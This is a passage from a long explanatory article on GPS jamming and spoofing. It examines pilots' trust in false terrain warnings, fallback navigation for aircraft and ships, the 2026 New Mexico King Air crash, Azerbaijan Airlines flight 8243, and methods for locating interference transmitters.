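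Some crews switch off the look-ahead part. OPSGROUP's guidance suggests inhibiting it at cruising altitude, if company procedures allow, to prevent false alarms. Crews may then forget to switch it back on before descending, so the workgroup advises them to set a reminder for a waypoint instead of a time, since spoofing may also have changed the clock. An unnamed airline pilot told CNN's Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026), that pilots sometimes have to use the inhibit switch to silence the alarms.

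Of the 1,997 respondents to the workgroup's survey, 74% had experienced spoofing. About 70% of all respondents rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme, and 91% rated it as at least moderate. Some 77% reported at least a moderate effect on workload.

These answers show that many pilots consider spoofing a serious danger, but they don't show that pilots have stopped obeying warnings. A pilot may be extremely concerned because they still depend on the terrain system.

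Air traffic controllers' records suggest that many crews don't climb when they get a terrain warning. CANSO reports that controllers in one region next to a conflict zone filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024. They recorded 32 terrain warnings but only nine climbs without clearance. OPSGROUP reports 36 warnings and eight climbs for the first seven months of that year, probably from the same control centre. That is more warnings than CANSO counts for the full year, so someone seems to have reclassified a few cases.

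Those numbers are small, given that OPSGROUP called the number of false alerts "astounding". But controllers learn of a warning only if the crew mentions it or the aircraft does something unexpected. A warning that a crew ignores in cruise may never enter the records, so the records can't show what share of warnings crews ignore.

Ron Hay, president of the pilots' federation IFALPA, told CNN that the false warnings were becoming normalised, though he flies mainly over the Pacific and had not experienced spoofing himself. Aleksi Kuosmanen, chief flight instructor at Finnair, said that the airline's pilots were used to interference and could manage it. The FAA warns in its guide for pilots that trust in a system can be hard to regain. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), which summarises the FAA guide, lists mistrust and delayed responses to alerts among the possible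 effects on pilots. The worry is widespread and plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of how crews respond to genuine warnings before and after repeated false ones.

### Thirty pilots and three false systems

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), measured how pilots' responses changed within a single flight. They recruited 30 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320, who each flew a practice flight and then three simulated flights of about half an hour. The researchers attacked a different system on each of the three:

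- The terrain warning system ordered the pilot to pull up about 500 feet above the ground on the approach to Birmingham. It did so again, from slightly higher, on each later approach.
- The collision avoidance system detected up to ten aircraft that did not exist and ordered the pilot to climb or descend to avoid them.
- The instrument landing system gave a false glideslope, the beam that marks the correct descent path. It led towards the far end of the runway and set off no alarm.

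The table gives the number of pilots who responded in each way.

| Attacked system | First response | Later response | Would trust it later in the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 20 abandoned the landing; 10 landed with the alarm sounding | Of the 20, 12 switched it off and 8 landed with the alarm sounding | Yes 0, no 12, not applicable 18 |
| Collision avoidance | 29 obeyed its orders; 1 did not | 15 reduced it to traffic alerts without orders, 11 switched it off, 4 left it fully on | Yes 4, no 22, not applicable 4 |
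| Glideslope | 26 abandoned the landing; 4 corrected by eye and landed | All 26 used another way to land | Yes 1, no 25, not applicable 4 |

One passage in the paper implies that all 18 pilots in the "not applicable" group had switched off the terrain system, but according to the paper's count of actions, 12 had.

A single false terrain warning changed most pilots' behaviour. Of the 20 who obeyed the first one, only one obeyed the second, and that pilot switched the system off on the third approach. Pilots were much slower to turn off the collision avoidance system's orders. They received 4.5 on average before doing so, even though most recognised that the traffic was false.

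The difference may come partly from how easily pilots could check the warnings. A pilot 500 feet above flat ground in good weather can see that no mountain is near, but not seeing another aircraft doesn't prove that none is there. Pilots must also follow the collision avoidance system's instructions, and no checklist covered false ones. Three of the four pilots who left the system fully on thought the traffic was false but considered it too risky to turn the system down.

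After each of the two attacks that set off alarms, 29 of the 30 pilots reported at least some distrust of the system. After the false glideslope, 23 did, and some pilots correctly blamed the equipment on the ground instead of the aircraft. Eight stopped using the glideslope but kept using the beam that gives sideways guidance, which was still correct. Lee and See call this functional specificity, meaning trust that differs between functions of the same system. Nine others switched to a GPS-based approach. That was a good choice in this experiment, but in a region with spoofing it could have replaced one false source with another.

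The terrain alarm came from a simulated false radio-altimeter signal, so the attack was on the basic layer and did not involve GPS, though the pilot would hear the same order either way. A larger problem is that most of the pilots who switched the system off said they were sure where they were in relation to the terrain. After real satellite spoofing, a false map could make a pilot just as sure.

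The pilots knew that the study was about cyber-attacks, and they flew without a second pilot. Of the ten who landed despite the first alarm, seven had recognised it as false, and five of those gave the good weather as a reason. When asked what they would do in a real aircraft, 27 of the 30 said they would do the same as in the simulator, and the other three said they would abandon the landing. Since none of the warnings was genuine, the experiment could not show how many pilots would have ignored a real one. It also measured trust only during the flight, so it does not show whether any damage to trust lasts.

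### How much is a warning worth?

Bayes' rule shows how false alarms change the meaning of a warning. Write T for a real terrain threat and W for a warning. Then

P(T | W) = P(W | T) P(T) / [P(W | T) P(T) + P(W | no T) P(no T)]

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 meets a real threat, and that the system detects 99% of them. If it also gives a false warning on one flight in 10,000, the chance that a warning is genuine is

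0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

If false warnings occur on half of all flights, as they might on a badly affected route, the chance that a warning is genuine falls to about 0.002%, or one genuine warning for roughly every 50,000 false ones. A pilot who has flown that route for years and doubts the next warning is reasoning correctly.

It may still be right to obey. Write p for the chance that the warning is genuine, L for the loss if the crew ignores a genuine one, and C for the cost of obeying a false one. Assuming that obeying a genuine warning always saves the aircraft, obeying is better on average when

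p × L > (1 − p) × C

If only 0.002% of warnings are true, obeying them is worthwhile when the loss a true warning could prevent is more than about 50,000 times the cost of obeying. Smith and colleagues estimate that an abandoned landing in a Boeing 737 uses $77 of extra fuel and a second approach uses $139. Obeying 50,000 false warnings would therefore burn about $11 million of fuel. Losing an airliner with everyone on board is far worse, so if fuel were the only cost, crews should obey every warning.

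But an unnecessary climb can itself cause an accident. If more than about one in 50,000 such climbs ended in a comparable disaster, obeying every warning would do more harm than good. In the region that CANSO describes, one of the nine climbs without clearance led to a loss of separation. If that proportion were typical of false warnings that crews obey, one collision in every 5,600 such losses would be enough to cancel out the benefit. Nine climbs are far too few to establish the real risk, but even a very small risk per climb matters when nearly all the warnings are false.

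These averages also cover very different situations. At 37,000 feet, an aircraft is higher than any mountain on Earth, and the crew can confirm its height with the pressure altimeter, which does not use GPS. The chance that a terrain warning is genuine is then practically zero, so obeying it can only do harm. In cloud among mountains, the chance is much higher than on an average flight, and the crew has no quick way to rule out a real threat.

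The absence of a warning also becomes less reassuring. In the example, a flight with no warning has about a one-in-10-million chance of facing an undetected threat. If spoofing cut the detection rate from 99% to 50%, with false warnings still rare, the chance would rise to one in 200,000, or 50 times as high. Unlike a false alarm, a missing warning doesn't remind the crew that something is wrong, so it gives them no reason to reconsider.

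### Should crews obey every warning?

The main argument for obeying every warning is that a startled pilot has only seconds to judge whether it is real and may get it wrong. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had switched off the terrain warning because he assumed the database was at fault. The crash did not involve spoofing, but the captain reasoned much like a pilot who has grown used to false alarms.

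In its slides, the FAA reminds pilots to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures. It then sets out the choice pilots face after a false alert, which is to ignore it or to follow the checklist and fly the mandatory manoeuvre. Some participants in Smith's experiment worried that training with false warnings could teach pilots to distrust their systems.

OPSGROUP recommends a limited override, in which crews replace the immediate reflex with a short evaluation, "even 5 seconds", of whether the aircraft is at cruising height and whether they can see the ground. It makes an exception for warnings from the basic layer, which it says crews should obey without delay. The crew at Mount Salak would have had time for a five-second evaluation, since the investigators' simulation showed that they could have avoided the mountain by reacting within 24 seconds of the first warning. But at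 an approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 360 metres in five seconds, and some warnings leave much less time than the crew had at Mount Salak.

This kind of override has some precedent. According to Smith and colleagues, crews could already disregard a terrain warning below 1,000 feet above the airport if they were completely certain of their position. For navigation alerts during an approach, IFALPA advises that a crew in cloud can safely abandon the landing using a procedure that does not rely on GNSS. A crew that continues because visibility is good should check for obstacles and dangerous terrain by eye.

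In its July 2026 bulletin, the European regulator EASA acknowledges that false pull-up warnings have led to rapid climbs without clearance, but it tells crews who suspect spoofing to follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type. OPSGROUP found in 2024 that some of these instructions were strict but did not cover every case. It believes that applying them strictly increases the risk of a stall in cruise.

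Practice already varied more than the rules did. Tangel and FitzGerald report that some preflight briefings allowed pilots to ignore false pull-up warnings or turn off certain features. Airlines were also discussing whether pilots could reset affected systems with circuit breakers, but Boeing had not endorsed this for its 777. Andy Uribe, a security expert at the US pilots' union ALPA, said, "We don't want a do-it-yourself approach."

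The two positions are closer than they seem, because OPSGROUP does not want pilots to dismiss a warning just because most recent ones were false. The case for overriding a warning is strongest when the crew can rule out a terrain threat without GPS, either because the pressure altimeter shows that the aircraft is above all terrain in the region or because they can see the ground clearly. Otherwise, obeying is the better choice, because ignoring a genuine warning does more harm than obeying a false one. The two sides still disagree about whether startled pilots can make this check reliably in five seconds. Testing that would require an experiment that mixes genuine and false warnings.

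A single rule also fails when the same false warning returns on every approach. A crew that always obeys could go around repeatedly until it runs low on fuel, and OPSGROUP wants a procedure that prevents this. The pilots in Smith's experiment had to improvise, and 11 of the 20 who flew a second approach switched the system off.

Better equipment could reduce the need for such decisions. OPSGROUP wants manufacturers to prioritize protecting the terrain system from spoofing, or at least letting crews reset it in flight. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told CNN that the systems should not retain false data and that he was disappointed manufacturers had not already fixed some of these problems. In the illustrative example, cutting false warnings from half of all flights to one in 10,000 makes each warning about 4,500 times as likely to be genuine.

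## What do crews fall back on, and when does that fail?

When a crew stops trusting its satellite position, it has to switch to another way of navigating, usually one that pilots and mariners used before GPS. This switch is called reversion. The older methods still work, but they take more effort and give a rougher position, and some now depend on GNSS too.

### Flying without GPS

In 2024, OPSGROUP compiled a checklist from its workgroup's pilots and from manufacturers, for crews to use alongside their airline's own procedures. Crews do much of the checklist before spoofing begins. They discuss where it is likely to start and end, which ground beacons will be in range, and what to do if an engine fails or the cabin loses pressure inside the area. Either emergency could force the aircraft down towards terrain while its map is unreliable, so the crew looks up safe altitudes in advance. They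 also set a mechanical watch and, where practical, plan a route along airways that run between beacons.

The inertial system needs a correct starting position, so at an airport inside a spoofed area, such as Beirut or Larnaca, the crew switches off the GPS input and aligns the system by hand.

About 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before an area where it expects spoofing, the crew deselects GPS and any hybrid mode in the route computer and sets the aircraft clock to run on its own. The crew may also decline a shortcut offered by a controller, because it would take the aircraft away from the beacons. Isolating GPS this early adds little position error. An inertial system that drifts by a nautical mile an hour will be about three-quarters of a mile out after 45 minutes, while the false signals over Iraq in 2023 produced displayed errors of 70 to 90 miles.

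Inside the area, the crew compares positions from different sources. Ground beacons give a bearing (VOR) or a distance (DME), and distances from two beacons place the aircraft where two circles cross. If the inertial and beacon positions agree to within a mile or two and GPS disagrees with both, GPS is probably wrong. A two-degree bearing error shifts the position by 1.7 nautical miles at a range of 50 nautical miles and by 3.5 at 100, which is accurate enough for cruising but not for flying through a valley.

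OPSGROUP also suggests a handheld GPS receiver, placed so that the airframe shields it from signals near the horizon. But this check can easily fail. The business jet crew who nearly entered Iranian airspace in 2023 lost GPS on both their iPads as well as on the aircraft.

If the autopilot starts to turn unexpectedly, the crew can select heading mode, which makes the autopilot hold a compass heading instead of following the computed route. They then report the interference and their position to the controller, and other crews on the frequency hear the warning too. A controller with radar can confirm where the aircraft is and give headings to steer.

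After the signal returns, OPSGROUP suggests waiting for a period of normal readings, for example ten minutes, before selecting GPS again. The time and date should be right, and the ground speed should be consistent with the airspeed. Even then, the crew treats the equipment as suspect. They avoid approaches that need GPS unless they are certain that everything works, and they check that the go-around route does not need it either. A crew about to cross the Atlantic warns the oceanic controllers early and may get a lower altitude or a longer route. OPSGROUP judged that crews could recover fully in flight from most encounters, but that a growing number of aircraft reached their destination with serious failures.

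Landing is the hardest part of a flight to do without GPS. A typical GPS approach requires the aircraft to stay within 0.3 nautical miles of the final track, and an inertial system drifting at one nautical mile an hour is off by that much after 18 minutes. The crew then needs a ground-based landing aid or a clear view of the runway and the terrain around it.

### Fixing a ship's position by hand

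INTERTANKO tells officers who detect interference to select the second position sensor and check whether any of the four satellite systems still gives a valid position. This is a sensible first step if one receiver has broken or the jamming covers only some frequencies. Spoofing can fool both receivers, so INTERTANKO also tells officers to verify the position by other means.

Near land, the officer measures the radar distance to two or more charted points and draws a circle around each. The ship is where the circles cross. A visual bearing on a lighthouse or headland gives a line instead, and a one-degree error shifts that line by about 160 metres at 5 nautical miles. Officers can enter these lines on ECDIS by hand, as the best two Portuguese Navy teams did in the simulator.

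Parallel indexing gives a continuous check without plotting anything. Suppose the planned track passes two miles from a headland. The officer draws a line on the radar screen, parallel to the track and two miles from the ship on the headland's side. As long as the headland's echo moves along the line, the ship is on track. If the echo moves between the line and the ship, the ship is getting too close. The officer also compares the depth under the keel with the chart, which helps where the seabed slopes but is of little use where it is flat.

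Between fixes, the officer estimates the position from heading, speed and time. An unnoticed current of one knot makes that estimate a mile wrong after an hour, so INTERTANKO warns against relying on it in coastal or confined waters. Far from land, a sextant can provide a fix if the ship carries one and the sky is clear.

All this plotting takes people, and INTERTANKO advises putting more of them on the bridge. It also advises calling the master at the slightest doubt and seeking open water. If the officers can't work out where the ship is in relation to nearby dangers, they should stop it, which an aircraft can't do. But stopping in a crowded strait is also dangerous, particularly when other ships are broadcasting false positions.

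Crews turn to their fallbacks only once someone doubts the display. Arora (2026), a loss prevention director at the ship insurer UK P&I Club, considers partial degradation particularly dangerous because the wrong data may still look credible.

### Backups that depend on GNSS

INTERTANKO lists the gyrocompass, the autopilot and the radar among the equipment that a GNSS failure can affect. The gyrocompass matters because officers take bearings with it. It points slightly away from true north when the ship moves, by an angle of roughly

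δ = arctan [V cos C / (900 cos φ + V sin C)]

where V is the ship's speed in knots, C its course and φ its latitude. The compass corrects for this using a speed that, on some ships, comes from GNSS. If a ship is heading north at 15 knots at latitude 45° and a false signal reports a speed of zero, the compass leaves out a correction of about 1.4 degrees. A bearing on a lighthouse 5 miles away would then be wrong by about 220 metres. The error is small, but it affects a method that officers think of as independent of satellites. Radar distances do not depend on the compass, so they are safer.

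Aircraft have a similar problem with beacons, because the route computer chooses and checks them using the position it has calculated, which may be false. Pilots can tune beacons by hand if any are in range, but OPSGROUP notes that spoofing occurs in areas where beacons may be many hundreds of miles apart. Beacon signals travel in nearly straight lines, so even at 37,000 feet an aircraft can't receive one from more than about 240 nautical miles away. At 5,000 feet the limit is under 90 nautical miles.

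Authorities have also been closing beacons, largely because GPS made them seem redundant. In 2016 the FAA published a plan to cut its VOR network from 896 beacons to 588. The remaining beacons are meant to let a pilot who loses GPS reach an airport within 100 nautical miles and land there without it. That is a reasonable minimum for an isolated failure, but a 100-mile diversion is serious for an air ambulance or an aircraft short of fuel.

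Ships lost one fallback in 2010, when the United States shut down Loran-C, the land-based system that showed the correct position on the Royal Majesty while its GPS receiver was wrong. INTERTANKO describes two possible replacements. eLoran is a modernised version of Loran-C, and R-Mode, under test in the Baltic, lets a ship measure its distance from existing radio transmitters on shore. Comparing the R-Mode result with GNSS could also reveal a false position, and coastal stations could then warn ships nearby.

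### Skills that fade, and retraining

INTERTANKO calls navigating when GNSS is compromised a "critical, yet vanishing, skill". Officers rarely practise it because the satellite position is nearly always right. Todd Humphreys, whose team ran the yacht test, made the same point about pilots in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Military GPS Interference Disrupts Airline Flights* (2021): "I don't blame pilots for getting a little addicted to GPS." He thinks people are bad at staying vigilant for failures that almost never happen.

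INTERTANKO recommends retraining ships' captains and officers with regular GNSS failure drills, separate from the usual drills for a broken chart display. Each company would design a basic drill and write a one-page procedure, and captains would adapt the drill to their own ship. INTERTANKO also proposed adding navigation without reliable GNSS to the international convention that sets training standards for seafarers. Under the proposal, everyone who stands a navigational watch would have to demonstrate the skill both on a training ship and in a simulator. The International Maritime Organization let the proposal go forward to the convention's review phase in 2025.

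The proposal would reach officers whose companies run no drills. But much of the suggested training concerns a signal that has failed, and INTERTANKO says it focused on the consequences of a failed input to ECDIS. A drill that starts by announcing the loss of GPS gives officers practice in plotting by radar, but not in noticing that a plausible position is false. The proposed standard does include recognising when GNSS has become unreliable, but whether officers learn to do this depends largely on whether instructors falsify the position without telling them.

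### When every aircraft needs help at once

Asking a controller for headings works well when one aircraft has a fault. Interference affects many aircraft together, so they all ask for the same help at the same time. Suppose a controller is handling 15 aircraft, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing GPS. The chance that four lose it together is about

1,365 × (1/1,000)⁴ ≈ 1 in 730 million

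where 1,365 is the number of ways to choose four aircraft from 15. Under jamming, four is nothing unusual. The blog Fear of Landing's *GPS Jamming, Stop Buzzer, and the Crash Near Sierra Blanca* (2026) quotes a controller who handled flights out of El Paso in March 2024 during military jamming. Every departure needed a heading, and nearly every crew used the radio to ask what was wrong with their equipment. Storms were also forcing aircraft off their routes.

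Crews' questions are understandable. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for EASA's online community, writes that crews may not know at first whether the fault affects only their aircraft or the whole area. Stress can also make them focus on a technical problem and overlook the wider situation. A general announcement on the frequency would answer many of their questions at once.

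### An airport with no alternative

In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back to Helsinki. Finnair explained that approaches at Tartu needed a GPS signal. The airline then suspended its flights there for a month, and Hunt reports that the airport used the time to improve the ground-based landing systems that pilots rely on when they meet interference.

The aircraft could reach Tartu without GPS, but the crews had no usable approach for the last few miles, and skill could not make up for that. They probably did not lack practice. The airline's chief flight instructor told Hunt that most of its southbound flights from Helsinki encounter interference, so its pilots are among the most experienced in the world at handling it. Returning to Helsinki was a sound fallback, but the passengers did not reach their destination.

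The same disruption can be minor when crews have an alternative. In April 2026, a Finnair flight to Kirkenes, in northern Norway, encountered interference on its first approach and needed a second attempt.

### The New Mexico crash of 14 May 2026

An air ambulance crashed at night in New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two flight nurses on board, although the crew in theory had several ways to navigate without GPS. The aircraft, a small twin-engine turboprop called a Beech C90 King Air, was flying from Roswell to Sierra Blanca Regional Airport, near the mountain town of Ruidoso, to collect a patient. The US military was jamming GPS, and nobody has reported any spoofing of the aircraft.

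According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the crew's electronic briefing warned that GPS might be unavailable at 10,000 feet within 240 nautical miles of a point given only as coordinates, an area larger than metropolitan France. The jamming was due to run until 00:29 local time. Another notice listed the automatic weather station at Sierra Blanca as out of service.

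It is unknown whether the pilots took in the warning. They learned of the flight at 23:01 and left at about 23:52. According to *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, they had less than an hour for all their planning and checks. The table uses the NTSB's timeline.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:58:39 | The aircraft's recorded ADS-B reports drop from one every 2 to 3 seconds to about one a minute |
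| 00:00:26 | The controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet above their assigned 12,000 feet; they report losing GPS and say they need a heading |
| 00:01:17 | The controller asks a supervisor to get the jamming stopped |
| 00:01:46 | The controller gives a heading of 350°, roughly north |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor asks the military to stop |
| 00:07:34 | ADS-B reports return to normal |
| 00:08:06 | The crew reports "a visual on Ruidoso", but other radio traffic blocks the call |
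| 00:08:30 | The crew repeats the report and offers to continue visually; the controller then clears a visual approach |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume jamming |
| 00:10:27 | ADS-B reports thin out again, and at about this time the aircraft starts to descend |
| 00:14:45 | The aircraft begins to climb from about 9,400 feet |
| 00:15:26 | Last recorded position, about 250 feet from the point of impact |

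The aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains at about 9,950 feet, 230 feet below a radio station on the summit. The crash started a fire that burned 31,860 acres.

Right after reporting the loss of GPS, the crew asked for an approach that depends on it, which suggests they had not planned for an outage. During the turn north, they corrected this and asked for the conventional backup, the instrument landing system, which uses a radio beam. But the charts prohibit both approaches when pilots can't get the local altimeter setting, and an unrelated fault had kept the weather station that supplied it out of service since the afternoon. Fear of Landing points out that the NTSB's timeline includes no warning to the crew about this.

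The controller's headings worked as a fallback. The aircraft followed them north across the approach path, and the controller planned to line it up with the runway through right turns. Before that happened, the crew saw lights and offered to continue visually. The crew then turned left instead, with the mountains between them and the airport.

### What part did the jamming play?

In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026), retired airline pilot John Cox said that losing GPS should not mean losing an aircraft. He reasoned that a crew able to see the runway should also have seen the mountain, and asked why they would have hit it.

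Darkness may be part of the answer. There was no moonlight, and an unlit ridge is hard to see against dark ground. The pilots also reported seeing Ruidoso, which may have meant the town. The airport is northeast of the town, on the side nearer the aircraft. When they made the call, they were about 31 miles from the airport at about 12,600 feet. The airport is at 6,814 feet and the ridge is about 14 miles from it. A straight line from the aircraft to the airport would have crossed the ridge at about

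12,600 − (12,600 − 6,814) × 17/31 ≈ 9,400 feet

which is well below the 10,180 feet of the radio station near the crash site. If the aircraft's position and the ridge were roughly in line, the mountain hid the runway. The crew could have seen the town's lights more easily, because a line to a more distant point crosses the ridge higher up. This rough calculation can't establish what they saw, but it shows that sight of Ruidoso was no assurance of a clear path to the airport.

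New Mexico's members of Congress wrote in a letter that it was "very likely" the crash would not have happened without the jamming, as quoted in *NM lawmakers demand answers from Pentagon after fatal medical flight crash* (Jones, 2026). There is a reasonable argument for that view. The jamming led the crew to ask for headings and change their approach, and the controller also had to attend to three other aircraft that had lost GPS, one of which had trouble identifying a ground beacon. Jamming may also have left the pilots without a moving map or terrain display in the last five minutes, when they most needed one.

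But the letter's argument has gaps. The northerly heading also suited the GPS approach that the crew first requested, so they might have flown a similar path with GPS working. GPS reception had apparently returned by the time they offered to fly visually, and on a visual approach the pilots are responsible for avoiding terrain. Investigators have not said what the cockpit displays showed or whether the aircraft had a working terrain warning system. An onboard tracking device recorded GPS positions throughout the flight, so at least one receiver kept working during the jamming.

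AOPA links the jamming to a difference of about 600 feet between that device's altitudes and those from ADS-B. The difference is weak evidence of a false reading, because ADS-B normally transmits altitude based on air pressure, which differs from GPS altitude on a warm night.

Another crew in the area made a different choice. In a 2025 safety report that Fear of Landing reproduces, pilots approaching Albuquerque at night lost both GPS units and their terrain display during military jamming. They refused to fly a visual approach among mountains without the terrain system, so they used the instrument landing system, accepted a strong tailwind and landed safely. Their instrument approach was available, unlike the one at Sierra Blanca, but their decision shows that a crew can treat the loss of GPS as a reason to rule out some ways of landing.

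The NTSB's preliminary report on the New Mexico King Air crash established only that GPS jamming was happening and that the crew reported losing GPS. As AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* explains, the report identifies no probable cause and connects no factor to the accident. Several accounts go further than this evidence. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes the report as the first in which the NTSB found GPS jamming to be a factor. Vasquez (2026), a New Mexico congressman, wrote to two cabinet secretaries that preliminary reports gave jamming a significant role. Funk expects the final report in 2027.

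### Testing at White Sands

The jamming came from White Sands Missile Range, where, according to the lawmakers' letter, the Air Force was holding an annual electronic warfare exercise called NAVFEST. Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the range, says that some tests there involve spoofing and that the Army places powerful jammers around the edge to drown out the false signals before they can mislead civil aircraft. He thinks the King Air probably met this "cover jamming". If so, the Army deliberately left civil crews without a GPS position to keep them from receiving a false one. That is normally safer, but every affected crew still needs a fallback.

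Controllers can ask the military to pause GPS jamming, a request known as "stop buzzer". On 14 May the request took more than six minutes to work. Nearly four minutes passed before the supervisor called the military, and the jamming stopped about two and a half minutes after that. Restarting the jamming took about a minute at most. The exercise had at most 19 minutes left when the supervisor allowed it to resume, so waiting until the aircraft had landed would have meant losing little test time. The supervisor knew that the crew was flying visually and may have assumed that they no longer needed GPS.

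Earlier safety reports, which Fear of Landing collected from a confidential US database, describe delays and refusals at the same control centre:

- In December 2021 a controller asked for a pause because an aircraft could not navigate safely, and got the answer "we're not doing that".
- In March 2024 a manager decided against a pause because the affected aircraft still had other ways to navigate.
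- In April 2024 several controllers asked for one, and a controller estimated that it took between 30 minutes and an hour.

A spokesperson for the range said it had never refused a request and received only a handful a year. Both accounts can be true, because most of the refusals in these reports came from aviation managers before the request reached the range. The reports are voluntary, and some appear to describe the same events, so they can't show how often managers refuse. The manager in March 2024 treated the existence of fallback navigation as proof that the situation was safe, but the controllers were providing much of it themselves and were running out of capacity.

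The military and the FAA are testing increasingly often because interference is rising worldwide and crews and equipment need to be prepared for it, according to the Department of the Interior. On the day of the crash, the FAA announced the range's next test, due to start five days later, in *GPS Interference Testing at White Sands Missile Range, NM 19 -22 MAY* (2026). In November, an industry group was still raising concerns about the danger of military tests to civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*).

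### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, and which accident came first

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, as Hunt summarises it, found that the crew encountered electronic interference, lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny. Fog made it difficult to land using beacons. After two failed attempts, the pilots decided to return to Baku. The aircraft then lost its primary flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan during an emergency landing, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board.

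In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russian air defence missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone had exploded near the aircraft. Weapon damage, not interference, therefore explains the loss of control. But the interference came first and may have kept the aircraft in danger for longer. Benoit Figuet, whose company SkAI tracks interference, told Hunt that it was not the primary cause but had prevented the landing. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thinks the aircraft would very likely have landed an hour earlier if its GNSS had worked.

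Their argument is plausible, but it assumes that a GPS approach would have succeeded in the fog, which was never tested. The signals that blocked the approach were also part of a battle against drones, and an aircraft arriving over Grozny that morning would have been at risk from air defences even with perfect navigation.

In both accidents, the loss of GPS took away the easiest approach, the crew turned to an alternative, and something other than a navigation signal destroyed the aircraft. Sources disagree about which was the first fatal accident involving interference, partly because they define involvement differently. AOPA writes that the King Air crash seems to be the first deadly accident in which interference with GPS played a part. Flight 8243 crashed almost 17 months earlier, so AOPA's claim is wrong if an interrupted landing is enough to count. The claim is still defensible if flight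 8243 is attributed entirely to the missiles.

Other claims are narrower. The New Mexico lawmakers call the King Air crash the first known case in which US military jamming contributed to a civil aviation disaster, which excludes flight 8243. Their claim still assumes that the jamming contributed, which the NTSB has not yet determined. Fear of Landing describes the crash as the first fatal accident in which the NTSB has cited interference as a potential factor.

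## Who is responsible, and how can anyone tell?

After the New Mexico crash, nobody had to search for the source of the jamming, because US authorities had announced the test in advance. Crews elsewhere seldom get such notice. When a government or newspaper then blames a state for an incident, the accusation usually combines four claims:

- Interference occurred, and the trouble was not a fault on board.
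- The transmitter was in a particular place.
- A particular state or group was operating it.
- The operator meant to affect that aircraft or ship.

Each claim needs its own evidence, but public accusations often go straight from a lost signal to a conclusion about the target.

### How investigators locate a transmitter

The cheapest method uses the ADS-B broadcasts of passing aircraft. A transmitter can affect only aircraft above its horizon, up to a distance of roughly

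d ≈ 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the aircraft and the transmitter in metres. For a transmitter at ground level, the limit of just over 400 kilometres at cruising height shrinks to about 225 kilometres when an airliner is at 3,000 metres. Analysts record where aircraft at different heights lose the satellites and regain them, then look for a transmitter position that would explain the pattern. The estimate is rough because receivers differ in how much noise they tolerate. Western airlines also avoid Russian airspace, so most observations of a Russian transmitter come from one side of it.

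False positions are easier to spot but can mislead investigators about the source. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces evidence from Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden. The six states counted 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025 whose reported positions circled Rostov, and they attributed these to a spoofer there. But the circles show only where the false signal placed the aircraft. The transmitter may have been elsewhere, just as the signals that made aircraft appear at Beirut in 2024 did not come from Beirut airport.

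Direction-finding stations measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter lies where their lines cross. Suppose two stations are each 100 kilometres from the transmitter and can measure a bearing to within one degree. At that distance, each line could be off by up to 1.7 kilometres to either side. The transmitter then lies within a square about 3.5 kilometres wide if the lines cross at right angles, but within a diamond about 20 kilometres long if they cross at 20 degrees.

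The six states took measurements from the ground and the air, and traced jammers and spoofers to Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. South Korea took measurements from nine places along its border and identified five sites in North Korea, according to evidence in ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2025). Neither submission states a margin of error. This hardly matters for identifying the country, since a transmitter traced to Kaliningrad or St Petersburg would still be in Russia even if the location were off by 20 kilometres.

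Low-orbit satellites can cover places that no ground station can reach. A satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, so a steady signal from the ground reaches it at a higher frequency as it approaches and a lower one as it recedes. The shift passes through zero when the satellite is closest to the transmitter, and how quickly the shift changes shows how far the transmitter lies from the satellite's path. Jamming noise often has no steady frequency to track, so analysts may need to compare when the same noise reaches two satellites.

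Todd Humphreys's group in Texas used a receiver on the International Space Station to trace jamming in the eastern Mediterranean to Khmeimim, a Russian-run airbase in Syria. In 2024 the group traced the Beirut spoofing to an airbase in northern Israel. Identifying a single airbase requires accuracy to within a few kilometres.

All these methods need measurements made while the transmitter is operating. The minutes of the ITU, the United Nations agency that governs radio frequencies, describe a dispute over shortwave broadcasts that shows the difficulty. Britain submitted data placing the source of the interference in China, while China's own monitoring detected none. One board member pointed out that the two countries had measured at different times, so their results did not necessarily conflict.

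### The flight to Plovdiv

On 31 August 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, flew from Warsaw to Plovdiv in Bulgaria. The next day a Commission spokeswoman said there had been GPS jamming and that the Bulgarian authorities suspected "blatant interference" by Russia, DW reported. BTA's *PM Zhelyazkov* quotes the Financial Times as describing a suspected Russian attack "targeting" von der Leyen that had disabled GPS at the airport. Some reports said the aircraft circled for an hour.

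The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 then published data that contradicted much of this. The flight had taken 1 hour 57 minutes instead of the scheduled 1 hour 48, and the aircraft's transponder had reported good GPS quality from take-off to landing.

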